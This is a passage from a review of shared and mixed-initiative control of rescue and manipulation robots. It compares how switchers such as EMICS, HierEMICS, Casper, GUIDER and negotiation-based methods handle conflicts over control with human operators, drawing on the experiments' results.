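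Chiou and colleagues also cite two studies suggesting that people with an internal locus of control have more difficulty with shared control. In *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System* (2011), Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues found that these people took longer than people with an external locus to drive a robot around an obstacle course. In *Inference of User Qualities in Shared Control* (2018), Acharya, Kunde and colleagues found that people with a highly internal locus gave the most commands, many of which conflicted with the software's. They still performed as well as people with an average score. Traded control may suit such operators better, since they can drive without interference once they take over. No study has yet tested this by comparing the two methods on the same people.

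### Who took part, and what the robots knew

The main experiments on shared control have similar limits.

| Experiment | Participants | What the software knew about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Javdani and colleagues, grasping | 10 people with robotics experience, 9 of them men | One of three objects |
| Javdani and colleagues, feeding | 23 able-bodied people | One of three pieces of food |
| Genua and colleagues | 20 people with an average age of 22 | One of six items |
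| Sha and colleagues | 16 male students aged 20 to 30 | The specific assembly task |
| Collier and colleagues | 24 people, most of them aged 30 or under | The exact object |

Small samples are more of a problem for the findings on preference than for those on speed, because some of the speed differences were very large. An experiment with 10 or 20 people can easily miss a moderate preference, so "no significant difference" does not mean that people liked two methods equally. Young volunteers who can use their hands may also value effort and control differently from people who need a robot arm to eat.

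The short lists of goals probably make shared control look better than it would in a damaged building. The operator's goal was always on the list, and the operator could not change the task halfway through. If the operator had wanted an object not on the list, early help might have moved the gripper the wrong way sooner. None of the five experiments measured how much time people would lose in that case.

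Most participants also had little time to get used to the software. In Sha and colleagues' study, they had five minutes to practise each method. One person in the grasping experiment disliked hindsight optimization at first, but began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Others might have changed their minds too with more practice. But the people with spinal cord injuries in Kim and colleagues' study had three weeks, and on average they were still more satisfied with teleoperation.

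## Why do the operator and the robot keep taking control back from each other?

In mixed-initiative (MI) control, the operator and the software can get stuck overriding each other when they are working towards different goals. Chiou and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved EMICS from the simulated maze to a real robot to see whether it would work as well in a more realistic setting.

### The real-robot trial

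The robot searched a long corridor, two offices and an open space in a university building in Birmingham, about 101 square metres in all. Operators sat elsewhere and relied on the robot's video and a map. They drove to three search areas in a fixed order and then back to the start. Each area contained a hazard sign and a stuffed animal that stood in for a victim. A meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After leaving each area, operators marked their findings on the floor plan.

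Twelve people, most of them men in their early twenties, each did one run with teleoperation, one with human-initiative (HI) control and one with MI control. The researchers varied the order of the modes and moved the signs and animals between runs, so practice should not have favoured any mode. Eight of the twelve had taken part in the group's previous experiment.

| Average per run | Teleoperation | HI control | MI control |
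|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Time spent marking the floor plan | 60.3 s | 54 s | 54.8 s |
| Mistakes on the floor plan | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of level | – | 9.08 | 15.08 |

People finished about 10% sooner with HI control than with teleoperation, and this was the only significant difference in completion time. MI control came in between, but the trial had too few people to show that it was slower than HI control or faster than teleoperation. In simulation, people had finished 11% sooner with MI control than with HI control, but in the real building they took 7% longer on average. Practice may have produced the advantage in simulation, or the advantage may have been real but cancelled out by conflicts in the building.

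The switching figures are some evidence of conflict. EMICS started 3.42 of the 15.08 switches in an average MI run, so the operators started about 11.7. That is 2.6 more than with HI control, although the software was supposed to save them some of this work. If operators reversed most of the software's takeovers, they would make roughly this many extra switches. But the averages don't show the order of the switches, and Chiou and colleagues did not report how many conflicts occurred.

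### How one cycle unfolds

The task was meant to keep people on the planned route. Operators only had to stop in the middle of each search area, where they could see both the animal and the sign by turning the robot. Some drove closer anyway, to read the letters on a sign or get better light on it. A typical conflict then went like this:

1. The operator leaves the route and slows down or stops near the sign, so the error builds up.
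2. EMICS switches the robot to autonomy, and it starts driving away from the sign.
3. The operator has not finished looking, so they press the button and steer back.
4. The error builds up again, and EMICS takes over again.

Many participants said they generally trusted EMICS because some of its takeovers made sense. But they also felt it stopped them from driving freely and was sometimes intrusive. Others thought it was redundant because switching control themselves was easy enough.

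A real search would probably produce more of these conflicts, because a rescue worker can't be sure that everything important will be visible from the middle of the room.

### Why a short pause did not help

EMICS waits a couple of seconds after each switch, but this did not prevent conflicts over control, which suggested to Chiou and colleagues that the conflicts develop over a longer period.

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to inspect a sign, the error takes 4 seconds to reach the trigger, and the pause lasts 2 seconds. If the operator always reclaims control immediately, the software will take over after 4, 10 and 16 seconds. With a 6-second pause, it will take over after 4 and 14 seconds. The pause would have to last at least 12 seconds to prevent a second takeover, and the first would still happen. Like a higher threshold, a pause that long would also delay useful takeovers. If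 the operator took control and then turned to the floor plan, the robot would stand still for 16 seconds.

The operator's button press would be a better clue, since it shows that they have just rejected a takeover. EMICS does not use this clue, so it treats the third takeover exactly like the first.

### What the two sides disagree about

When an operator drives the robot over to a sign without changing the destination on the map, the software has the wrong goal. Giving it the new destination would solve the problem.

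In other cases the goal is right, but the software lacks the context to interpret a manoeuvre. Some operators struggled to get through the doorway that the unmapped box had narrowed. They were still heading for the office, but EMICS detected only their poor progress and switched to autonomy. This was a bad place to switch, because the box hindered the software too. The rule about reversing, described earlier, covers one such manoeuvre, but not edging forward.

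The operator and the software can also use different standards for good driving. An operator may go slowly to search more thoroughly, while EMICS measures only how quickly the robot is approaching its destination. Chiou and colleagues think this mismatch was the main reason the assumptions behind EMICS failed. Better information about the destination would not resolve it, because even with the correct destination, the speed EMICS requires could differ from the speed the operator needs.

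Finally, the operator may reject a takeover that would have helped. Suppose an operator is marking the floor plan while the robot stands idle. EMICS takes over and starts the robot moving, but the operator has already had three unwelcome takeovers and takes control back. Chiou and colleagues say that when operators caused the conflict over control by overriding EMICS, they mostly did so because its behaviour seemed intrusive and aggressive. A few bad takeovers could therefore make the good ones less effective too. The trial does not show how often this or any of the other causes occurred.

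### Did the conflicts slow people down?

Runs in which EMICS made more switches tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.68. Chiou and colleagues suggest that conflicts may have wasted time, or that EMICS may have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

The second explanation is hard to dismiss because slow driving both triggers EMICS to switch control and delays the finish. Software switches and completion time could therefore rise together even if the takeovers did no harm. The total number of switches in MI runs, which should also rise when the operator and the software keep taking control back from each other, did not correlate significantly with completion time.

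With only 12 runs, the correlation is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.18 to 0.90. If the people who triggered EMICS most often were also slow with HI control, their difficulty with the task would be the likelier explanation, but Chiou and colleagues do not report this comparison. They nevertheless consider conflict the main reason why MI control did worse than in simulation. The operators' comments show that conflicts occurred and annoyed them, but the trial does not establish how much time the conflicts added.

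### Where a conflict starts

*A hierarchical framework to analyze shared control conflicts between human and machine* (Itoh, Flemisch and Abbink, 2016) identifies five possible sources of conflict. The framework was developed for shared control, with examples from driving, remote-controlled robots and surgery, but it also fits a robot whose control switches between the operator and the AI. The examples below apply it to a search robot.

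| Source of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The operator wants to read a sign, and the software is heading for the middle of the room |
| Information gathering | The operator can see a shiny wall that corrupts the laser readings |
| Information processing | Both detect a gap, but only the operator judges it wide enough |
| Decision-making | Both want to get past a pillar, but they choose different sides |
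| Action implementation | Both choose the same route, but they take a corner at different speeds |

These conflicts can look identical from the outside. EMICS would detect a slow robot in several of them, even though a new destination might resolve one and a better sensor another.

Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, make a related distinction between three layers of a task. When two people carry a table, moving it without dropping it is operational, deciding when to turn around is tactical, and deciding where to take it and why is strategic. They argue that sharing control at the operational layer works well only if the partners also cooperate at the other two. The operator who goes to read a sign has changed the plan at a higher layer, but EMICS can only switch who drives.

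Itoh and colleagues also point out that some conflicts are desirable. A conflict is a nuisance and can make performance worse when the person is right, but it may warn the person or prevent a mistake when the machine is right. A low rate of disagreement therefore doesn't by itself show that a system works well.

### When both sides push at once

In traded control, an operator who presses the button gets full control, if only for a few seconds. In shared control, the operator may never get full control. Chiou and colleagues note that the operator usually can't change the level of autonomy and take over, so the operator and the AI both keep influencing the robot while they disagree.

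When the operator and the robot pursue different goals, the result can be a standstill. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, simulated a person and software steering the same object towards two points 0.6 units apart, with each command given equal weight. When neither side changed its goal, the conflict never ended. With the settings they used, the object stops where the two commands cancel out, about 0.25 units from the person's goal and 0.35 from the software's.

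Varga and colleagues measure this kind of conflict in two ways. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the measures are

$$\text{opposition} = \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}, \qquad \text{effort mismatch} = \frac{\big|\,\lVert u_h \rVert - \lVert u_a \rVert\,\big|}{\lVert u_h \rVert + \lVert u_a \rVert}$$

where $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_a$ is the software's and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Opposition is 0 when both push in the same direction and 1 when they push in opposite directions. Effort mismatch is 0 when they push equally hard. At the standstill, opposition is 1 and effort mismatch is 0. In a second simulation, the software gradually adopted the person's goal and the conflict disappeared. But Varga and colleagues gave the software that goal in advance, which is the information EMICS lacked when its operators went to look at a sign.

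In haptic shared control, motors push or pull on the joystick or handle, so operators can feel a disagreement. They can resist by pushing harder, but this takes extra effort. Smisek, Mugge and colleagues point out that guidance with a fixed strength gives the software a fixed amount of authority, which may not suit a complex task. They tested a system with eight people in which the operator's grip changed the strength of the guidance, partly as a "manual override" for when the software malfunctions. They compared a rule in which a tighter grip strengthened the guidance with one in which it weakened the guidance. An operator might grip harder either to steady a movement or to resist it.

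### Measuring and reducing the opposing forces

Haptic control makes conflict easier to measure because a disagreement about the path produces a force. For the master's thesis *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, de Jonge (2012) asked 12 people to move a handle around a narrow loop as if they were carrying a nuclear rod through a power plant. They did 20 laps at a time and had to start again if they hit the walls more than twice.

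Motors pulled the handle sideways towards a guidance path with the force

$$F = k\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance between the path and the handle's predicted position 0.1 seconds later, and $k$ is 100 newtons per metre. A handle 5 mm from the path would therefore meet a force of 0.5 newtons, about the weight of a 50-gram object. The device had no sensor for the force of the person's hand, so de Jonge used the guidance force as an estimate of how strongly the two sides were opposing each other.

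The guidance started from either the centre line of the loop or the person's average path when working without help. In half of the conditions, the path also adapted between laps. Wherever the person had strayed at least 2.5 mm from it, the path moved 20% of the way towards where they had gone. If someone consistently kept 5 mm to one side, four adjustments would reduce the gap to about 2 mm and the force from 0.5 to about 0.2 newtons. The adaptation would then stop because the gap was below 2.5 mm.

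| Guidance path | Average guidance force | Steering corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Centre line, fixed | 0.201 N | 238° per second |
| Person's own path, fixed | 0.211 N | 205° per second |
| Centre line, adapting | 0.136 N | 213° per second |
| Person's own path, adapting | 0.137 N | 205° per second |

Adaptation reduced the average force by about a third, whichever path the guidance started from. People also rated the adapting guidance as more helpful and felt that it counteracted them less. But although adaptation reduced conflict, it did not make them faster, reduce their errors or lower their workload scores in this task.

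Surprisingly, fixed guidance along a person's own path did not reduce the average force. De Jonge suggests this is because guidance changed how people moved. With guidance, they finished laps in about 40% less time, and at higher speeds they preferred a different line through the corners, so the recorded path no longer matched the one they wanted to take. De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2016) give the same explanation in *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*. They report that individual paths reduced conflicts but did not eliminate them, and that adaptation was the most promising method for repetitive movements.

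This method is of limited use to a search robot, which rarely makes the same movement 20 times. De Jonge did not intend it for unexpected obstacles either. In cars, where drivers repeatedly take similar bends, giving the software a more natural path may be enough. *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* describes a simulator experiment in which a redesigned controller reduced conflicts by a factor of 2.3 and the driver's steering effort by a factor of 3.2. Much of the improvement came from a path that better matched how drivers intended to enter a curve.

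These experiments probably make conflict look milder than it would be in a damaged building. Van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues note in *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation* that researchers mostly test haptic guidance with error-free models of the remote environment. If the model is wrong, the guidance may pull the operator's hand towards an obstacle, and the operator ought to resist.

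A low force would not be reassuring in that situation, because the operator might have given in. Something similar may have happened in de Jonge's experiment. The only participant who preferred the fixed centre line to their own path had used the centre-line guidance first and seemed to have adapted their movements to it. This was harmless in a loop with accurately mapped walls, but an operator who adapted to faulty guidance in the same way would show hardly any conflict with it before a collision.

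## Can the robot prevent conflict by inferring the operator's intent and attention?

EMICS has no information about why the robot has stopped, so it takes control from an operator who has stopped to read a sign. Chiou and colleagues suggested that the switcher could use information about the operator's intent to detect when its ideal speed was the wrong standard. Members of the same group later built a successor, HierEMICS (Hierarchical EMICS), which uses estimates of whether the operator is looking at the screen and which place they are trying to reach. In a simulated trial, HierEMICS roughly halved the number of conflicts over control.

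### Estimating attention with a webcam

Petousakis and colleagues estimated the operator's attention using an ordinary webcam mounted on the operator's screen. A neural network estimates how far the operator's head is turned to the left or right. The software smooths this angle over time, then compares it with angles from a pilot experiment to judge whether the operator is looking at the screen. Petousakis and colleagues chose head pose over eye tracking because most good eye trackers need special equipment and head movements are easier to detect.

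While the operator is looking away, the switcher keeps the robot in autonomous mode, or switches it to that mode if the operator was driving. This should help when the operator forgets the robot. It also addresses the risk that EMICS may hand a struggling robot to an operator who is too busy to drive.

Eight people each explored a simulated arena twice, once with the new switcher and once with the older one. In each run, the laser readings became noisy while the person was also comparing rotated objects. The older switcher responded to the noise by giving the person control of the robot in the middle of this task, which frustrated some people. The new switcher left the robot in autonomous mode.

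People averaged 8.5 correct answers with the new switcher and 7.6 with the old one, and their average workload scores were 30.4 and 34.9. Neither difference was significant, and completion times were almost identical, but the trial was too small to detect modest benefits. Leaving the robot in autonomy spared the operator an interruption, but it did not reduce the noise or help the robot drive.

### Estimating the operator's destination

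The second estimate comes from BOIR, short for Bayesian Operator Intent Recognition. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition*, describe how it works. BOIR needs a map and a list of places the operator might want to inspect. For each place, it measures the length of the route there, $l$, and the angle between the robot's heading and the place, $\phi$. It rescales both to between 0 and 1 and calculates how well the place fits the robot's position and heading:

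$$\text{fit} = e^{-\phi/0.6}\; e^{-l/0.4}$$

The smaller divisor makes route length count for more than heading. Using the route instead of the straight-line distance helps when a place is close but behind a wall. BOIR then uses Bayes' rule to combine the fit with its previous estimate. It also assumes a 20% chance at each update that the operator has switched to a different place.

Suppose an operator turns the robot towards a hazard sign. In this example, the rescaled values run from 0 for the best of the three places on the list to 1 for the worst, and all three are equally likely at first.

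| Place | Route length (rescaled) | Angle (rescaled) | Probability after one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard sign | 0 | 0 | 73% | 86% |
| Middle of the room | 0.25 | 0.25 | 26% | 14% |
| Corridor | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.2% |

BOIR would identify the sign quickly, but only because the sign is on the list. If the sign were missing from the list, BOIR would assign the middle of the room, one of the two remaining places, a probability of 98% after one update.

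Panagopoulos and colleagues tested BOIR with four experienced operators, who each drove a simulated robot through four scenarios five times. The table shows how often each method's current prediction was correct. Of the two older methods, one estimates the goal with a confidence function and the other uses Bayes' rule with straight-line distances.

| Scenario | BOIR | Confidence function | Bayes with straight-line distance | BOIR with a click |
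|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing destination midway | 85% | 89% | 62% | – |
| Places hidden behind obstacles | 94% | 54% | 18% | – |
| Three places in sequence | 68% | 55% | 57% | 91% |
| Two of five places, chosen at random | 65% | 58% | 33% | 96% |

BOIR's accuracy fell when several places were roughly in line. In the third scenario, the routes to the first two places were about the same length, but the robot initially faced the second place more directly, so BOIR tended to choose the wrong one.

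The last column shows the results when operators could click on the map to mark their destination. A click sets that place's probability to 95%, which then falls steadily to 35% over ten seconds. Accuracy naturally improves when the operator gives the answer. Still, a click takes little effort and could prevent a conflict that analysing the robot's movements would not.

### The ranked rules

HierEMICS uses these estimates in seven rules, which Panagopoulos and colleagues rank by how critical they are. A higher-ranked rule overrides those below it. The following simplified version is not the exact rule set. It combines the attention rules from the earlier switcher with the new rule about exploring and the original EMICS rules:

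1. If the operator is driving but not looking at the screen, switch to autonomy.
2. If the software is driving and the operator is not looking at the screen, stay in autonomy.
3. If the operator is exploring in teleoperation, make no change.
4. If the error is large but the robot is reversing, make no change.
5. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level of autonomy.
6. Otherwise, make no change.

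Suppose the operator has stopped at the hazard sign and is reading it on the video. The smoothed error builds up as before, and EMICS would take over after 22 updates. In the ranked version, the first two rules do not apply because the operator is looking at the screen. The third rule applies because the software has inferred that the operator is exploring, and it keeps the robot where it is. The error is still large, but the rule that would act on it ranks below the third.

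If the operator then turns away to mark the floor plan, the first rule applies and the robot drives on. The operator would usually want this, but would be annoyed if they had turned away only to check something and meant to look at the sign again.

The rule about exploring can also prevent a useful takeover. An operator who stops near the sign to answer the radio, while still facing the screen, might look exactly like one who is reading the sign.

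### The trial

Thirteen people took part in a simulated disaster-response and inspection task that compared HierEMICS with EMICS.

| Average per run | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by the experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Changes of level | 28.15 | 16.38 |

People had fewer conflicts, but completion time and overall workload did not differ significantly. This is another reason to doubt that conflict was the main cause of the slow mixed-initiative runs in the university building, although a study of 13 people could easily have missed a modest improvement.

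The experimenters' and participants' conflict counts fell by the same amount, about five per run. Their agreement is reassuring, but the counts were not fully independent, because participants reported conflicts aloud. Switches also fell by about 12 per run, or 2.3 for each conflict avoided. This is close to the two switches expected if each avoided conflict had involved one takeover by the software and one button press to undo it.

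Panagopoulos and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.23 for collisions, which would not be significant. This is probably a misplaced decimal point, because their test statistic of *Z* = −2.266 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.023. If each person did one run with each switcher, the averages imply totals of 16 collisions with EMICS and 3 with HierEMICS. The improvement looks real, but with so few collisions, one or two bad runs could account for much of it.

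The trial cannot show how much each signal contributed, because HierEMICS added both at once. It also did not test whether HierEMICS is better than human-initiative control, where this kind of conflict cannot occur. In the university building, human-initiative control had the shortest average time. HierEMICS would need to make enough useful takeovers to justify the conflicts it still causes.

### Why conflicts remained

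About half of the conflicts remained even though the software started with a list of the places of interest. In a real search, a victim or a leaking pipe may be somewhere nobody has marked. The operator would stop to look, and the software might classify the stop as poor driving or infer interest in the wrong place. Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest that image recognition could add new places to BOIR's list during a search, but this would help only if the robot recognized the object before the operator drove to it.

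Some of the remaining conflicts may have come from errors in estimating attention. *Human Gaze and Head Rotation during Navigation, Exploration and Object Manipulation* (2024) describes head orientation as a rough estimate of where someone is looking. People can move their eyes without turning their heads. Petousakis and colleagues' attention measure also uses only left-right head rotation, so it could miss an operator looking down at a floor plan directly in front of the screen. Even perfect eye tracking would not show whether someone looking at the video was thinking about the robot or listening to the radio.

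Better goal estimates would also do little about conflicts over speed, like those at the narrowed doorway in the university building. The trial did not sort the remaining conflicts by cause, so it is unclear whether better sensing or a different standard of good driving would reduce them more.

### Casper

More recent systems can consider goals that nobody has listed in advance. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets both images and text. The robot, Casper, has two arms on a wheeled base. The operator drives it with a 3D mouse while watching live video.

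As the operator drives, Casper detects objects in the scene, and a model lists things the operator might be trying to do, such as "pick up the apple". A second call to a model chooses among them using recent images marked with the gripper's outline and an arrow showing its motion. Casper repeats this prediction several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The operator hears the suggestion and presses a key to accept or reject it. If the operator accepts, the robot carries out the action and then returns control.

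The model can use common sense that BOIR lacks. In one test, the operator was holding a jar of pasta, and the gripper had moved close to a box of sweetener. Methods based on distance predicted that the operator wanted to pour the pasta into the box, while Casper predicted the pan.

Liu and colleagues asked 13 able-bodied people to do three tasks: pour pasta into a container, carry a toy to another room, and open various doors. Each step had several plausible choices. The researchers compared Casper with teleoperation and two methods that chose the target mainly by distance. To help those two methods, they let Casper choose the type of action for them.

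| Average | Teleoperation | Nearest goal | Bayes with distance | Casper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 76.4% | 40.3% | 45.0% | 88.9% |
| Completion time | 256.0 s | 248.0 s | 253.1 s | 218.5 s |

Casper had a significantly higher success rate than every other method. People rated it as less work than teleoperation on every part of the NASA-TLX except their own performance. The two simpler methods succeeded less often than no assistance, so a poor guess about intent can lower the success rate.

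Casper often failed when carrying out actions. Several participants found it slow, and some said it was imprecise when pressing a door button or tapping a card. One complained that it sometimes understood the goal but failed to finish, leaving the robot in "a state where it was harder to control". Inferring the operator's intent correctly is therefore not enough to justify taking over.

Casper is also still limited to a list, but of actions instead of places. Its eight actions include picking up, pouring, opening doors and driving to an object. It could offer to drive to a hazard sign, for example, but not to look at the sign slowly from several angles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Casper cannot represent a preferred path or style of movement, which some operators and EMICS disagreed about.

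The Casper study tested assistance and did not measure conflict for control. Casper could not have produced the cycle seen with EMICS, because it takes over only after the operator agrees. This makes it closer to human-initiative than mixed-initiative control. For the same reason, it cannot rescue a robot whose operator is too distracted to press a key. The study does not show what would happen if Casper's predictions could trigger takeovers without the operator's agreement.

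### Inferring intent without a list of actions

In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) also remove the list of actions. Their model, VIM, takes a few images and describes both the current movement and its purpose in free text, such as "pick up the apple" and "put the apple on the plate". They trained it on 5,500 recordings of robot arms. A VLA model then uses the description as an instruction and finishes the task.

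VIM's descriptions of the purpose scored 0.82 on new recordings, on a scale where 1 means two descriptions match almost perfectly in meaning. GPT-4o, the general-purpose model behind Casper, scored 0.47 without extra training. VIM's score fell to 0.72 when neither the action nor the purpose had appeared in its training labels. A system can therefore work without the list, but VIM is less reliable with unfamiliar goals, which are the ones a search robot most needs to recognize.

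In five tasks with a real arm, VIM reduced the time people spent driving by 35% compared with GPT-4o. But the operator again had to confirm each prediction, and the tests did not cover mobile robots. Jia and colleagues also say that VIM cannot yet give a trustworthy measure of its own confidence. A switcher would need that measure to decide when to act on a prediction without the operator's confirmation.

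*Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes GUIDER, which is closer to what a search robot would need. It is designed to estimate which area a wheeled robot's operator is heading for, and then which object they want to grasp. It scores every part of the map instead of listing places. It projects the robot's current motion 5, 10 and 30 seconds ahead and raises the scores near the projected positions, especially around objects.

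Five people drove a simulated robot through five versions of a task. GUIDER's predictions of the destination were steadier than BOIR's, with median stability of 93–100% across the versions, compared with 60–100% for BOIR. This would help a switcher that acts on predictions, since frequent changes in the prediction could cause needless switches. But Contreras and colleagues ran GUIDER on recordings afterwards, so they did not test whether it would help or annoy operators.

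Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) later tested *GUIDER* on recordings from a real robot arm. The correct object was among GUIDER's candidates in all 20 steps, and the system reached a confident prediction after 3.7 seconds on average. The recordings came from one operator, and the researchers did not test the part of the system that predicts where a robot is driving.

That part would still have difficulty with the hazard sign. GUIDER updates its estimate of the destination only after the robot has moved 30 cm, so it gets no new evidence from an operator who has stopped. Its map records obstacles and free space, so a sign flat against a wall may not stand out. *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance* (2025) proposes giving GUIDER a written description of the mission, which could indicate that the operator is looking for signs.

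## Can the operator and the robot settle a disagreement by consent, negotiation or trust?

When HierEMICS misjudges the operator's attention or destination, the operator and the software still override each other. Chiou and colleagues call this way of transferring control an "aggressive override" and suggest that the two could negotiate instead. Other proposals require consent, give more control to the side that has earned more trust, or let the robot try to change the operator's mind.

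### Asking for consent

Under a consent rule, one side can take control only if the other agrees. At the hazard sign, the software would ask to take over, the operator would refuse, and the robot would stay where it was. If neither side gives way, the current driver keeps driving, so the cycle of takeovers cannot start. Flip-Team, the method that compares the two possible drivers, follows this rule while the person is driving.

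*Addressing agent disagreement in mixed-initiative traded control for confined-space manufacturing* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2017) deals with disagreement in factories where robots work in tight spaces. Owan's later dissertation, *A Learning Approach for Extending Human-Robot Collaboration to Manufacturing-Specific Tasks*, lists fragility in unusual situations among the limits of shared autonomy for this kind of work. Consent is also fragile in unusual situations, because an operator is least likely to have time to answer in an emergency.

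If the software treats silence as a refusal, it can't help an operator who has lost the connection or forgotten the robot, as with Flip-Team and Casper. It could instead treat a few seconds of silence as agreement. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, allow for this in self-driving cars, where the system may take over if the driver doesn't respond. But an operator absorbed in reading a faint label might also miss the request, and the robot would drive away as before.

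A consent rule also requires the operator to agree before the software hands over control. If the laser fails while the software is driving, the software needs to hand over, but the operator may be busy on the radio and refuse. Chiou and colleagues suggest that a switcher might insist on a hand-over in a critical situation, which a strict consent rule would forbid. If the operator refuses, the robot's best option may be to stop.

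Some designs infer consent from what the operator does. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot takes full control when the user lets go of the joystick, so that people can delegate once they see that the robot has understood them. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions this kind of inference, because it is unclear whether a person has consented when a robot works out their goal and acts on it without being asked. For example, an operator might let go of the joystick to read a sign, without agreeing to let the robot drive away.

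### Negotiating before a deadline

In a negotiation, each side starts by accepting only its preferred option and gradually accepts less preferred ones. Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020) set out this method in *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level* for a self-driving car whose passenger can propose manoeuvres on a touchpad. They treat the passenger and the software as equals, arguing that as sensors improve, the software will often have information the passenger lacks.

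Each side gives every option a value and sets a minimum that it will accept. With time $t$ running from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, the minimum is

$$U_{\min}(t) = U_{\text{best}}\,(1 - t^{1/\varepsilon})$$

where $U_{\text{best}}$ is the value of its favourite option and $\varepsilon$ is its concession rate. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the minimum falls steadily to zero. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, it stays high until shortly before the deadline. Each side offers the least valuable option that still meets its minimum, and accepts the other's offer if that is worth at least as much as its own.

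In the paper's example, a car and the person in it approach a junction. The car judges options only by total journey time, and the person only by the delay at the junction. The values below follow from the times in the paper.

| Option | Time to destination | Delay at junction | Value to the car | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 390 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Straight on | 140 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
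| Right | 80 | 40 | 1 | 0.20 |

If both use $\varepsilon = 1$, the person starts by asking to go straight on, then offers left at $t = 0.2$. The car insists on right until $t = 0.43$, when it offers straight on. The person accepts because they prefer this to left. The simulation by Rothfuß and colleagues also ended with the car going straight on.

They then let the car adapt. It used Bayes' rule to estimate the person's priorities and concession rate from their offers, and chose its own concession rate by weighing a better result against a longer negotiation. It conceded more slowly and got its right turn. This works because, under the formula with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ throughout, the car would not offer to go straight on until $t = 0.84$, but the person would accept a right turn at $t = 0.8$.

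In these simulations, another program played the person and made offers at random times. A real passenger could refuse to concede. One who kept asking for left would get it from the non-adapting car at about $t = 0.8$, when the car's minimum had fallen to 0.21. The software always concedes by the deadline, but a setting that made it concede very late would leave the car almost no time to turn.

The same method could help at the hazard sign. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deadline is 10 seconds and each side values its own preference at 1. The software values leaving the operator in control at 0.4, and the operator values letting the robot drive on at 0.3. If both sides concede steadily, the software gives way after 6 seconds, one second before the operator would have. An operator who had only paused to answer the radio might value letting the robot drive on at 0.8, and would give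 way after 2 seconds. Negotiation could therefore distinguish two situations that EMICS cannot.

However, the result also depends on the concession rates. If the software used $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it would take 7.7 seconds to concede, and the operator reading the sign would concede first, even though nothing about the sign or the robot had changed. The method also assumes that the operator can make offers while reading, but making them could be as distracting as the takeovers.

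Researchers have since tested a negotiating switcher against EMICS with human operators. The negotiating switcher avoided conflicts for control, and operators using it had fewer collisions and found it less intrusive than EMICS. This is better evidence than the driving simulation, but a switcher could also reduce conflict by yielding control more often, without getting better at deciding who should drive.

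### Predicting which driver will cope

Another way to reduce conflict is to make takeovers that the operator is more likely to agree with. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, built a switcher that looks ahead instead of waiting for the robot to slow down. It divides the route into areas and identifies the difficulties in each one, such as rough ground or laser noise. It then chooses the level of autonomy with the best expected robot health, the score based on the robot's vitals:

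$$\text{chosen level} = \arg\max_{a} H(F, a)$$

Here $F$ is the set of difficulties in the next area, $a$ is a level of autonomy, and $H$ is the average health of earlier simulated robots in those conditions. The operator can still switch levels at any time.

The switcher makes its choice only when the robot enters an area. An operator who overrides it should therefore be able to drive without interference until the next area, so a disagreement ends after one exchange. Stopping to read a sign would not trigger a takeover. But the switcher also would not take over if the operator forgot about the robot in the middle of an area.

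Fifteen people drove a simulated robot through a rescue arena with this switcher and with EMICS, in varying order, and 14 produced usable data. They also compared rotated objects, but had instructions to put the robot's safety first. The experimenter told them that neither they nor the AI had ultimate authority, and asked them to say "conflict" when they had to overrule the AI.

| Average per run | EMICS | Predictive switcher | *p*-value |
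|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 | 0.001 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.009 |
| Changes of level | 13.7 | 11.8 | 0.41 |
| Completion time | 170.9 s | 177.8 s | 0.25 |
| Share of time in teleoperation | 36% | 45% | 0.016 |
| Response time on the object task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s | 0.026 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 50.0 | 46.7 | 0.22 |

If each conflict consisted of one takeover and one override, conflicts accounted for about 13 of the 14 changes of level with EMICS, but only 4 of the 12 with the predictive switcher. Participants seem to have accepted most of the predictive switcher's decisions. One said it made the switches "that I would have". Nine of the 14 participants preferred it, four had no preference and one preferred EMICS.

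The predictive switcher achieved this agreement, but people took about a third longer to respond to the object task and did not finish sooner. Ramesh and colleagues think the responses were slower because the switcher gave people more of the driving.

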